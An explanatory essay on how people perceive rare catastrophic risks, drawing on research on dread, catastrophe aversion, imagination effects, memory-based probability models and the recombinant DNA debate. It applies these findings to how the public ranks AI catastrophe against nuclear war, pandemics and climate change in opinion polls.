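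Slovic accepts that lay people often lack information, but argues that their ratings also reflect concerns that a death count leaves out. People may reasonably object more to a risk that others impose on them than to one they choose, and they may reasonably object to a factory that makes money for one town and pollutes another. They may also care whether a danger will last for generations. The review *High impact low probability events* similarly says that it is "not entirely accurate" to call lay judgments irrational when people are weighing more factors than experts do. The nuclear power study is also consistent with this view, because someone who learns that the figures describe nuclear power also learns that it produces long-lived waste, which the figures may not have covered.

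Slovic adds that an accident can be alarming because of what it implies about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting concern, because people already understand how trains crash, but a small accident in a new technology may show that the people in charge do not understand it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter rules and greater opposition to nuclear power. It is reasonable to learn from a near miss, though some of that reaction may have been excessive.

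The two readings fit different parts of the evidence. People who drive to avoid dying in a plane, and so face a greater risk of dying on the road, are making a mistake by their own standard, at least if another wave of hijackings is unlikely. Travellers could not be sure of that in October 2001. But it is not the same mistake to accept slightly more deaths overall in order to avoid imposing a danger on people who never agreed to it.

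The ratings give mixed support to the claim that consent and fairness drive dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that whether a risk was voluntary predicted almost nothing once they allowed for the other traits. They suggest that voluntariness may stand in for fairness or personal benefit. Whether the people at risk were also the people who benefited had no clear effect in their main analysis, but it did have one when they simplified the ratings. The concern about future generations has much stronger support.

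### Do people mind more when many die at once?

Slovic's reading also suggests that people place special weight on avoiding many deaths at once. Economists call this catastrophe aversion, and they test for it by comparing options with the same expected number of deaths. For example, a danger certain to kill 200 people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million both have an expected toll of 200, but a catastrophe-averse person would rather face the first. More generally, when two options have the same expected toll, the more catastrophic one is the one whose possible tolls are more spread out.

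It can make sense to prefer either spreading a group's risk or sharing it. The US president and vice-president fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. A family of four who know that one of several planes has a fault, but not which one, might prefer to fly together so that none of them is left to grieve.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies in which people chose between such options on behalf of society. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to the opposite of catastrophe aversion, three support it and three are mixed. For instance, researchers asked 222 people in London whether 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent thought the single accident was worse, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were.

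Rheinberger's own study of road accidents estimated the strength of this preference by modelling the badness of an accident that kills *d* people as *d* to the power γ. If γ is 1, people care only about total deaths, and if it is above 1, they are catastrophe averse. The estimate was 0.84, so an accident that kills six people counts as about 4.5 times as bad as an accident that kills one. One possible reason is psychic numbing, the failure of feeling to grow with the number of victims. Participants also explained that they would hold officials responsible for many small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck.

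Some of the other results are weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophes. In one study, people had to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders who might catch a fatal disease. Equal shares would give everyone a 10 per cent chance of dying, while unequal shares would give half the islanders a 5 per cent chance and the other half 15 per cent. The expected toll was 10 deaths either way, and 52 of 53 people chose equal shares. This counts against catastrophe aversion because equal shares make the toll more variable, but the difference is so small (a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths rather than 2.96) that people were almost certainly choosing what seemed fair.

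Wording also affects which risks people accept. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people, and offered a choice between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78 per cent of respondents chose the gamble, compared with 28 per cent when the same outcomes were described as lives saved.

Two of the three results in favour of catastrophe aversion came from unusual settings. The participants in one study were 22 senior French officials responsible for public safety. The other study was about nuclear accidents, and its participants focused on how many people would die and paid little attention to the probability. People may therefore be catastrophe averse about the hazards they dread but not about road or rail accidents. All the studies used hypothetical disasters, and most involved fewer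 than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that could kill billions.

The surveys of dread are compatible with these choices. People may dread nuclear power partly because it could kill many at once, yet not put saving 300 people in one disaster ahead of saving 300 in separate accidents. They may also doubt the official probability of a reactor accident, whereas participants in these studies were given exact probabilities. Extinction would differ from all these cases because there would be no future generations. Danger to future generations was the strongest predictor of dread in Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, so people could dread extinction intensely without being catastrophe averse in the economists' sense.

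### Where AI falls on the map

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) placed AI on a map of this kind in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. Participants rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 on overall risk, five traits related to dread and four related to how unknown a hazard seems. The table gives the averages.

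| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing (fraudulent emails) | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

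Generative AI had by far the highest score for unknown risk of the seven hazards, but ranked only fourth for dread and second from last for overall risk. Workers who dreaded it more also tended to think it was riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the hazards. How unfamiliar they found it had almost no correlation with how risky they thought it was (−0.05).

The result doesn't show whether people dread an AI catastrophe. Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI for participants as software that produces text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. Participants were therefore rating tools that many of them probably used at work, alongside crimes such as identity theft. AI scored above average for dread among these seven hazards, but its score of 4.39 was only slightly above the middle of the scale. Nuclear war and pandemics were not on the list,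 so the study doesn't show how AI compares with them.

People seem alarmed by particular uses of AI. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes a German study by Brauner and colleagues in which 1,100 people each rated 15 scenarios from a pool of 71. They gave high risk ratings to AI in warfare, AI making life-and-death decisions and AI monitoring private life, but thought AI helping with everyday tasks was fairly safe. Their risk ratings had little or no relation to how likely they thought the scenarios were. Someone may therefore call a use of AI very risky because its consequences would be terrible, without expecting it to happen.

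Brauner and colleagues asked for a single risk rating and did not measure dread and unknown risk separately. Still, the uses of AI that alarmed people most have traits from the dread group, such as being fatal or involuntary. When asked what AI rules should aim for, 45 per cent of respondents chose human control and oversight, the most common answer.

Researchers sometimes assume AI's place on the map without measuring it. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, describe AI as high in novelty and low in perceived control, but their data come from a Pew survey that did not ask about dread. They sorted 5,255 American adults by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks and put 29.1 per cent in a group they called "Extreme Alarm". The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving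 hazards such as speeding. Part of some people's concern about AI may therefore come from a general tendency to worry about dangers rather than from any trait of AI.

No one in these studies rated an AI catastrophe. By definition, it would have many of the traits in the dread group. It would be catastrophic, uncontrollable or both, few of its victims would have agreed to the risk, and it could end or harm every later generation. It would also be new, hard to observe in advance and poorly understood by science. If people rated it accordingly, it would fall in the same corner of the map as reactor accidents and radioactive waste. Ordinary chatbots rate much lower on dread, so a poll about "AI" in general may mix two very different hazards.

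### Dread without a clear picture

The traits in the unknown group are mostly that people can't see the hazard, have no experience of it, don't know when its effects will appear, and hear that scientists don't understand it either. A hazard can therefore score high on unknown risk because nobody can picture it. Nobody has seen what an AI system would do if it escaped human control, which makes the danger both less concrete and more unknown.

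A hazard can score high for unknown risk without being dreaded, as microwave ovens do. Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that newness did not clearly predict dread, and the Italian workers considered AI very unfamiliar but not very risky. People seem to dread a hazard when they also believe it is deadly, uncontrollable or a danger to their descendants. They can come to believe this through an argument, without a past case or a clear image.

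Nuclear power shows that people can dread a hazard even if they don't think it has killed many people. The League members ranked it first before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, when they thought it killed hardly anyone. But they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and of bomb tests, which may have shaped how they imagined a nuclear power accident. Genetic engineering is a better example, because it had no earlier disaster like Hiroshima associated with it. On Slovic's map it is near the top for unknown risk and slightly above the middle for dread.

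Dread therefore does not require concreteness, which weakens the simplest form of the neglect hypothesis, that people neglect AI catastrophe merely because they can't dread something abstract. They may still seldom think about it. Survey respondents are prompted to rate how terrible a hazard would be, but in daily life something has to remind them of it. Someone could give AI catastrophe the highest dread score in a survey and then not think about it for months.

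## How do people judge a danger that has never happened?

People have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they may judge how likely one is by how plausible a story they can tell about it, as Tversky and Kahneman conjectured. Psychologists have tested part of this idea by asking people to imagine an event and then estimate its chances, but the events were usually much more ordinary than an AI catastrophe.

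### Picturing an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the defending college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season game, but they did not predict a better season record. Having some students also explain the outcome they had imagined made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

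Imagining Carter's victory gave the students no new information about him. They may have guessed what the experimenter hoped to find, but that is a less likely explanation for the results of a later experiment by Gregory and colleagues. Homeowners who were asked to imagine enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later got the chance (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*).

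In a 1985 experiment by Sherman and colleagues, people who imagined catching a disease with easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, trying to imagine them made the disease seem less likely. People apparently took the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they wouldn't catch it.

This result could support either hypothesis about AI. Someone who tries and fails to imagine software escaping human control may conclude that it is improbable, but someone who thinks of armed robots can imagine it easily. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* makes a similar theoretical point about the climate, without testing it. It argues that unprecedented and abrupt changes are harder to imagine than familiar ones and may therefore fail to influence decisions.

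Repeatedly imagining an event may strengthen the effect if the event arouses emotion. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had people imagine possible future encounters with others. Repetition made pleasant and unpleasant encounters seem more plausible, but not neutral ones. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, the average plausibility rating was 2.93 for events that participants had imagined often and 2.60 for those they had imagined less. The difference is small, and people can find an encounter plausible without thinking it likely. Still, a frightening scenario could come to seem more plausible to someone who keeps imagining it, even without new evidence.

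The wording of a question can also make an unlikely event easier to imagine. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* gave mock jurors written murder cases in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence and the defence called this a coincidence. The jurors took that claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

People who explain why an event might happen tend to think it more likely, an effect that Hirt and Markman (1995) describe as robust in *Multiple Explanation*. In one early study, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later commit suicide or give money to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. One account is that explaining an event makes supporting arguments easier to recall. Another is that people temporarily assume the event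 is true, consider how well the evidence fits it, and forget to consider how well the evidence fits anything else.

Both accounts suggest the same remedy, which is to have people explain a different outcome as well. Hirt and Markman found that this removed the bias even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, because people then began to think of other possibilities themselves. It worked better when they found the second outcome plausible. A poll that asks only about AI catastrophe may therefore get higher estimates than one that first asks people to explain how AI might lead to another outcome they find plausible.

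### Adding detail to a story

People who warn about a new danger usually describe how it might come about, and the description can change how likely the danger seems. Adding a detail to a story never makes it more probable, because P(*A* and *B*) can never exceed P(*B*). This is called the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* that people often break it when *A* looks like a cause of *B*.

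One group of students estimated the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the flood caused by an earthquake. Professional forecasters also rated the more specific event as more likely. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent, while another put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 per cent.

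These results show that at least one group in each pair was wrong, but not which one. Students who saw only the word "flood" may have forgotten that earthquakes can cause floods. If so, the detail reminded the other group of a real danger, and 3.1 per cent may have been the better estimate. A detailed story about AI could similarly help by describing a route to disaster that the listener had overlooked. But the listener would be wrong to think that story more probable than AI catastrophe by all routes combined.

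Only some details make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged chance of a crime if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't something people would have thought of anyway. They suspected that a rise in oil prices added less to the estimate for a fall in oil consumption, raising it from 0.22 to 0.36 per cent, because readers had already thought of prices. A detail that clashes with the rest of the story makes it seem less likely. People thought it less likely that a dull accountant was both bored by music and played jazz for a hobby than that either was true. By the same reasoning, a film about AI could make the danger seem less likely to viewers who notice that its machines behave unlike any computer they know.

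People make this mistake less often when they think about a definite number of cases. When 147 students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second. Only 25 per cent of another group did so when asked how many men out of 100 fit each description. The rate fell to 11 per cent when people also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. This method is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because nobody can picture 100 civilisations and count how many lost control of their machines.

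### Where the pictures come from

Carroll told the students what to imagine, but outside the laboratory people have to work that out for themselves. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) propose a model in which people judge new risks by using memories of other things to imagine them. The paper gives the advent of AI as one example of a change that forces people to do this.

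When someone thinks about an event, memories compete to be recalled. These include personal experiences and things learned from the media. Let *S*(*e*) be how similar a memory *e* is to the event, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of recalling that memory is its similarity divided by the total similarity of all the person's memories *u*:

*r*(*e*) = *S*(*e*) / Σ *S*(*u*)

A person asked about dying of COVID-19 is therefore more likely to think of a death from pneumonia than of a murder, especially if they have many memories of pneumonia.

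The person then uses the memory to simulate the event, that is, to picture it happening. The chance of succeeding, σ(*e*), also rises with similarity. The estimate from memory, *M*, is the average of these chances, with each memory counted in proportion to how likely it is to be recalled:

*M* = Σ *r*(*e*) × σ(*e*)

People may also have heard an accurate statistic, *p*, and may simply repeat it. If θ is the chance that someone relies on memories instead, the average estimate across many such people is:

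average estimate = (1 − θ) × *p* + θ × *M*

There are no accurate statistics on the risk of AI catastrophe, only experts' guesses, so memories probably influence people's judgments of it more than they would for a disease with known death rates.

If people counted only real cases, they would assign zero probability to anything that had never happened. In the model, people can also use memories that resemble a new event to imagine it, so their estimate can be above zero. The model predicts that people will, on average, overestimate an event that is rare enough, because they have few real cases to forget and many other memories that help them imagine it.

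Memories can also lower an estimate. A new memory raises the estimate only if σ(*e*) is greater than *M*, that is, if it helps the person picture the event better than the average memory does. Otherwise it takes the place of more useful memories, which Bordalo and colleagues call interference.

### COVID-19 and cyberattacks

The idea for the model came from three surveys of 4,525 Americans in 2020. Respondents estimated how many out of 1,000 people infected with COVID-19 would die. The median estimate was 3.3 per cent and the mean was 8.6 per cent, while scientists put the figure at about 0.68 per cent. The estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 1.2 to 11 per cent.

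Some of the disagreement about COVID-19's fatality rate had little to do with the disease. People who had recently been in hospital for another reason gave an average estimate of 11.8 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for everyone else. The surveys also asked how many Americans have red hair. The third of respondents with the highest guesses put the fatality rate at 12.2 per cent, and the third with the lowest put it at 7.0 per cent. Bordalo and colleagues take a high guess about red hair as a sign that someone relies heavily on imagination and memory.

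Older respondents thought they were less likely to die if infected than younger ones did, though their true risk was far higher. Respondents aged 18 to 30 put their own chance of dying at 8 per cent on average, and those aged 69 or over put theirs at 3.6 per cent. The true figures were about 0.01 per cent for the young and 4.7 per cent for the old. Older people were also more optimistic about other people's chances, so they weren't just denying their own danger. According to the model, they had lived through so many other troubles that memories of these made it harder to imagine death from a new disease.

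Later waves of the survey asked about past hardships. People who had caught COVID-19 gave higher estimates, although all of them had survived it. People who had survived another life-threatening illness or an injury gave slightly higher estimates, and those who had experienced hardships less like COVID-19, such as poverty or military service, gave slightly lower ones. The model predicts this order, but the surveys can't show that the memories caused the estimates. All the measured factors together explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in answers. The model also needed a new test, because the researchers had built it to explain surveys they had already seen.

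In May 2023, researchers ran a study with 3,000 people and registered the plan in advance. They first asked some participants to recall identity theft, others a struggle with money, and others the loss of a loved one to illness. A control group got no reminder. All participants then estimated their chance of suffering significantly from a major cyberattack on the United States within five years, and how many people like them would. At the end, everyone rated how similar such experiences were to a cyberattack.

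The table gives results only for people who answered the arithmetic questions correctly and had such a memory to recall when asked. Effects are in standard deviations of the cyberattack estimates.

| Memory | Similarity to a cyberattack (1 to 7) | Effect of having had the experience | Further effect of a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 5.95 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Struggling with money | 3.22 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
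| Losing a loved one | 1.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The two effects in the bottom row are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But among participants who saw more similarity between losing a loved one and a cyberattack, a reminder of such a loss raised estimates of an attack's likelihood by 0.22. It had almost no effect on the others. Participants rated similarity after giving their estimates, so some may have seen a resemblance only because they had just called an attack likely.

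The experiment is good evidence that memories of other troubles can affect how people judge a new danger, because the researchers assigned the reminders at random. The evidence for interference, where one memory crowds out others, is weaker. Across all participants, the effect could easily have been chance, and it was clear only among the half who seemed to rely most on experience. The model is also somewhat hard to refute. Reminders of identity theft worked equally well whether or not people thought it especially similar to a cyberattack, and Bordalo and colleagues explain this by saying that very similar memories come to mind even without a reminder.

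### Two people with the same memories

An example with invented numbers shows what Bordalo and colleagues' model implies about AI catastrophe, which they did not ask about. Suppose Anna and Ben each hold 10 memories of war footage, 10 of COVID-19, 10 of films about hostile robots and 100 of using a chatbot without harm. Neither has heard an expert's estimate. They differ only in how closely they think the films resemble a real AI catastrophe. Anna gives the films a similarity of 0.8, while Ben considers them silly and gives them 0.1. For simplicity, assume the chance that a memory helps someone picture the disaster is a tenth of its similarity.

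| Memory | Number held | Similarity | Chance of picturing the disaster | Chance of recall, Anna | Chance of recall, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War footage | 10 | 0.3 | 3% | 13% | 19% |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% | 9% | 13% |
| Robot films | 10 | Anna 0.8, Ben 0.1 | Anna 8%, Ben 1% | 35% | 6% |
| Harmless chatbot use | 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 43% | 63% |

The chances of recall are rounded. Multiplying each one by the chance of picturing the disaster and adding the results gives 3.8 per cent for Anna and 1.5 per cent for Ben. If the true probability were 2 per cent, Anna would overestimate the danger and Ben would underestimate it, even though they had seen the same films and used the same chatbot.

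Further experience could move their estimates in opposite directions. If both saw ten more pieces of war footage, Ben's estimate would rise to 1.7 per cent, because war footage would help him imagine the danger better than most of his memories do. Anna's would fall slightly, to 3.7 per cent, because the footage would displace some of the films she remembers. If Anna instead built up 1,000 memories of harmless chatbot use, her estimate would drop to 1.6 per cent, and she would go from overrating the danger to underrating it without learning anything about the systems that might cause it.

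Chatbots might lower estimates even faster than this. The example uses one measure of similarity for both recall and imagination, but Bordalo and colleagues accept that a memory can be easy to recall and still do little to help someone imagine an event. They suggest that a heart attack may help people imagine a death from COVID-19 better than flu does, even though flu is more like COVID-19 overall. Chatbots share a name and a technology with the feared system, so people may recall them readily but get little help from them in picturing a disaster. If their similarity counted as 0.5 for recall, and their chance of helping stayed at 1 per cent, 100 chatbot memories would lower Anna's estimate to 2.0 per cent.

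The example doesn't show whether most people are like Anna or like Ben. To find out, researchers would have to ask people which of their memories seem similar to an AI catastrophe, then measure how watching actual AI films affects their estimates.

### The case for neglect

Wiener attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to three causes: the unavailability heuristic, "mass numbing" (or psychic numbing), and underdeterrence, meaning that those who create the risk have too little to fear from the law. This account seems to conflict with the COVID-19 surveys, in which people overestimated a new danger. But people who give a high estimate in a survey may seldom think about the danger otherwise, and so may prepare for it as if its probability were zero.

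Everyday experience encourages people to underestimate rare dangers. A draft of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98 per cent and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2 per cent. It loses $10.20 on average (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2), yet someone who tries it 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of never seeing a loss (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Most people who judge by their own results will therefore give the rare loss too little weight. The third who do see a loss may then give it too much. Nobody could learn from human extinction in this way, because nobody would survive it.

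People who have lived through small disasters may still underestimate larger ones. Yudkowsky cites a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. When dams and levees prevent the regular small floods, people build on land that a large flood can still reach. If people judge AI the same way, a run of minor failures, such as chatbots giving wrong answers, could reassure them about larger ones.

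Psychic numbing concerns how much people care about a danger, however likely they think it is. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They probably pictured a single exhausted bird and chose an amount based on that image. In another study, when the stated risk of death from drinking water rose 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold. Arithmetic of Compassion reports the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that sympathy can begin to fade when two people need help instead of one.

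Yudkowsky also cites evidence that concern for human lives grows roughly with the logarithm of the number at stake. On that scale, a disaster that killed eight billion people would cause only about 43 per cent more concern than one that killed eight million. This could explain why people care too little about extinction compared with lesser disasters, but not why they would rank AI below nuclear war or a pandemic with a similar death toll, since the effect would be the same for all three. The neglect hypothesis can explain that ranking only by the lack of past cases.

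Yudkowsky suspects that people also think about extinction differently from other deaths. People who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can discuss the end of humanity calmly, as if it belonged to novels and myths. He presents this as a personal observation and notes that psychologists had not yet run experiments on extinction risks specifically. He also warns against using psychology to settle whether a danger is real. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike, and calling stories about asteroids immature does not improve their estimate.

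The public often worries more than experts do about familiar hazards that people have seen do harm. Wiener makes the testable prediction that the reverse is true of rare catastrophes, with experts worrying more than the public. He argues that precaution is most justified where a society can't learn from experience, but warns that careless precautions could create catastrophic risks of their own.

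### The recombinant DNA debate

In the 1970s many people became alarmed about recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms, although it had never harmed anyone. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study that looks for lessons about AI, describes how in 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step would have been to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and after discussing them with colleagues, Berg decided not to go ahead.

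Researchers at a 1973 conference wrote to the heads of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine about the hazards of recombinant DNA and published the letter in *Science*, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0*. Hardy writes in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate* that the public joined the debate within a year of its start. The National Library of Medicine's *Biotechnology as the manipulation of life* says that experts largely kept the debate to themselves at first and lost control of it in the mid to late 1970s.

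By then people could picture the danger. *Regulating Biotechnology Research* (Fogelman, 1987) cites a 1976 letter to *Science* in which Erwin Chargaff compared the researchers to Dr Frankenstein making "little biological monsters". It also cites reports of a "hairy nine-foot creature". Some people argued that all the research should stop because nobody could rule out a killer strain of *E. coli*. Legislators wanted to control the work, and protesters came to meetings with banners.

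Several of the scientists regretted what they had started. The magazine Distillations quotes James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, calling the moratorium on some of the experiments "a silly emotional response". In 1977 Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". If they were right, talking about a hypothetical danger had made it seem real, much as imagining Carter's victory made it seem more likely.

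But the public, unlike Carroll's students, had also learned that leading scientists had stopped their own experiments because they thought the work might be dangerous. An outsider could sensibly take that as evidence. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* pointed out that the experts also disagreed about whether laboratories could contain the organisms. The article said that the eventual uses of the technology, such as "correcting" people whom society considered defective, were probably a graver threat than an accident. People with that worry could oppose the research without believing that an epidemic was likely. To separate the effect of imagery from that of evidence, researchers would need to know how likely people thought an epidemic was before and after the debate.

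Events fit Wiener's prediction at first, since the experts worried before the public did. They fit it less well later, when many of the scientists came to think the public was too alarmed. The debate also shows that a danger can get legislators' attention without having harmed anyone, so people don't always neglect what has never happened. But the danger from recombinant DNA was easier to imagine than the danger from AI. Anyone who had lived through an influenza epidemic could picture how an escaped germ might spread. The closest thing most people remember to software escaping human control is a computer virus, which they probably think of as a nuisance rather than something deadly.

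## Where does the public rank AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

AI ranks behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and usually behind asteroids, when pollsters make people choose between threats to humanity. The gap is much smaller when people rate each threat separately. By 2026 most Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but few voters counted it among their most important issues. People can therefore cite polls to argue either that the public neglects AI or that it is panicking about AI.

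### Rankings from 2016 to 2025

When the polling company YouGov asked British people in 2016 what was most likely to cause human extinction, 38 per cent chose nuclear war, 31 per cent climate change, 27 per cent a pandemic and 26 per cent a meteor strike (YouGov, *Brits agree with Donald Trump*, 2016). *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports YouGov's British figures for 2023, when people could pick up to three causes from a list. Nuclear war had risen to 55 per cent, climate change to 38 and pandemics to 29, while 17 per cent picked robots or AI.

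Between those two polls, COVID-19 killed millions of people and gave almost everyone a memory of a pandemic, yet pandemics gained only two points. Nuclear war gained 17 points, probably because Russia had invaded Ukraine, even though there had been no nuclear attack. The neglect hypothesis, which attributes AI's low ranking to its lack of past cases, does not easily explain why a terrible and recent pandemic had so little effect on the ranking of pandemics. COVID-19 may have persuaded people that humanity can survive a pandemic. In a 2024 poll of five countries, described in The Elders' *Existential threats*, 68 per cent of respondents thought the lessons of COVID-19 had prepared the world for the next pandemic.

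American answers in 2025 looked much like the British ones. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 US citizens, put nuclear war at 55 per cent, climate change at 34, a pandemic at 26, an asteroid at 22 and AI at 16. Six weeks later, in *The Rapture* (2025), YouGov asked 1,101 people the same question after a series of questions about the end of the world in Christian prophecy. AI fell to 12 per cent, just behind "a religious apocalypse" at 14. The earlier questions may have drawn attention away from AI, but each poll has a margin of error of almost four points, so the drop could also be due to chance.

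The Elders, a group of former political leaders, commissioned the only one of these polls to reach beyond Britain and the United States. In August 2024 their pollsters questioned 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Sixty per cent called AI a significant threat, compared with 71 per cent for pandemics and 76 per cent for climate change. A separate question asked whether nuclear weapons were a source of insecurity, and 58 per cent said they were, but this figure can't be compared directly with the other three.

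The last two polls are American, conducted in April 2023 by YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The table groups the polls by what respondents had to do. A dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable.

| What people did | Poll | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023, 2,444 adults | 42% | Second place | 8% | 4% |
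| Named three causes without a list | Elsey and Moss, Britain, July to August 2024, 1,452 adults | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% |
| Picked causes from a list | YouGov, Britain, September 2016 | 38% | 31% | 27% | – |
| Picked up to three from a list | YouGov, Britain, 2023 | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| Picked up to three from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025, 1,128 adults | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% |
| Picked up to three from a list | YouGov, US, September 2025, 1,101 adults | 51% | 35% | 26% | 12% |
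| Rated each cause as likely | YouGov, US, April 2023, 1,000 adults | 70% | – | – | 44% |
| Said they were concerned about each cause | The same poll | 66% | 52% | 53% | 46% |
| Called each a significant threat | The Elders, five countries, August 2024, 10,659 people | – | 76% | 71% | 60% |

### How the question changes AI's share

The share of people who treat AI as a likely cause of extinction ranges from 4 per cent to 44 per cent in these polls. The lowest and highest figures both come from American polls in April 2023, so most of the difference between them must come from the question asked. Country and year could explain some of the variation across the polls, since the 9 and 17 per cent figures are British and a year apart.

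When pollsters ask people for the single most likely cause of human extinction, they learn only each person's top choice. If everyone in a country believed that nuclear war had a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and AI a 9 per cent chance, AI would score zero, even though everyone took it almost as seriously as nuclear war. The 4 per cent for AI in the Rethink Priorities poll therefore shows that few Americans thought it was the most likely cause, but not how many thought it was a serious threat.

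People who can pick three causes have room for second and third choices, but the threats still compete for the three places. In the August 2025 poll, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI. Democrats were far more likely to pick climate change (56 per cent against 12), which left them fewer places for anything else. Elsey and Moss suspect the same thing happened in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seldom mentioned climate change and tended to mention AI the most.

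When people rate AI without having to choose between risks, the party difference reverses. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. The change in question format can't explain the whole reversal, because Democrats also became more worried during that year.

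Asking people to name threats without giving them a list comes closest to measuring availability, since respondents can name only what comes to mind. Elsey and Moss asked for three things likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, and 9 per cent of British adults mentioned AI or robots. An earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory found about 7 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the Netherlands. Although few people can remember an asteroid causing harm, more people mentioned asteroids and other cosmic events (25 per cent) than AI.

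The comparison with YouGov's list is the best evidence in these polls that people overlook AI. Most of Elsey and Moss's respondents named three threats, while people who used the list picked about two on average, so every threat should have scored higher without the list. Climate change scored 58 per cent without the list and 38 with it, and pandemics scored 37 and 29, but AI's share was about half as large without the list. Perhaps AI doesn't occur to people until they see it on a list, as the neglect hypothesis predicts. But Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may think of AI and leave it out for fear of looking silly, in which case science fiction may be keeping the figure down.

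Rethink Priorities had looked for signs of such embarrassment in its American poll. It asked people how likely they thought extinction from AI was, and how many other Americans they thought would call it at least moderately likely within ten years. Nine per cent called it that likely themselves, but on average respondents guessed that 18 per cent of Americans would. People may have been attributing to others a belief they were unwilling to admit, or they may just have guessed badly, since the question is an odd one.

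When people rate each threat separately, they can rate AI highly without rating anything else lower, and almost every threat scores highly. In the YouGov poll that produced the 44 per cent figure for AI, 25 per cent of Americans thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When Americans could pick only up to three causes in 2025, 2 per cent chose aliens. The 44 per cent figure therefore shows less concern about AI than it seems to. YouGov also set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities set limits and got much lower figures, with 9 per cent calling extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 per cent within 50.

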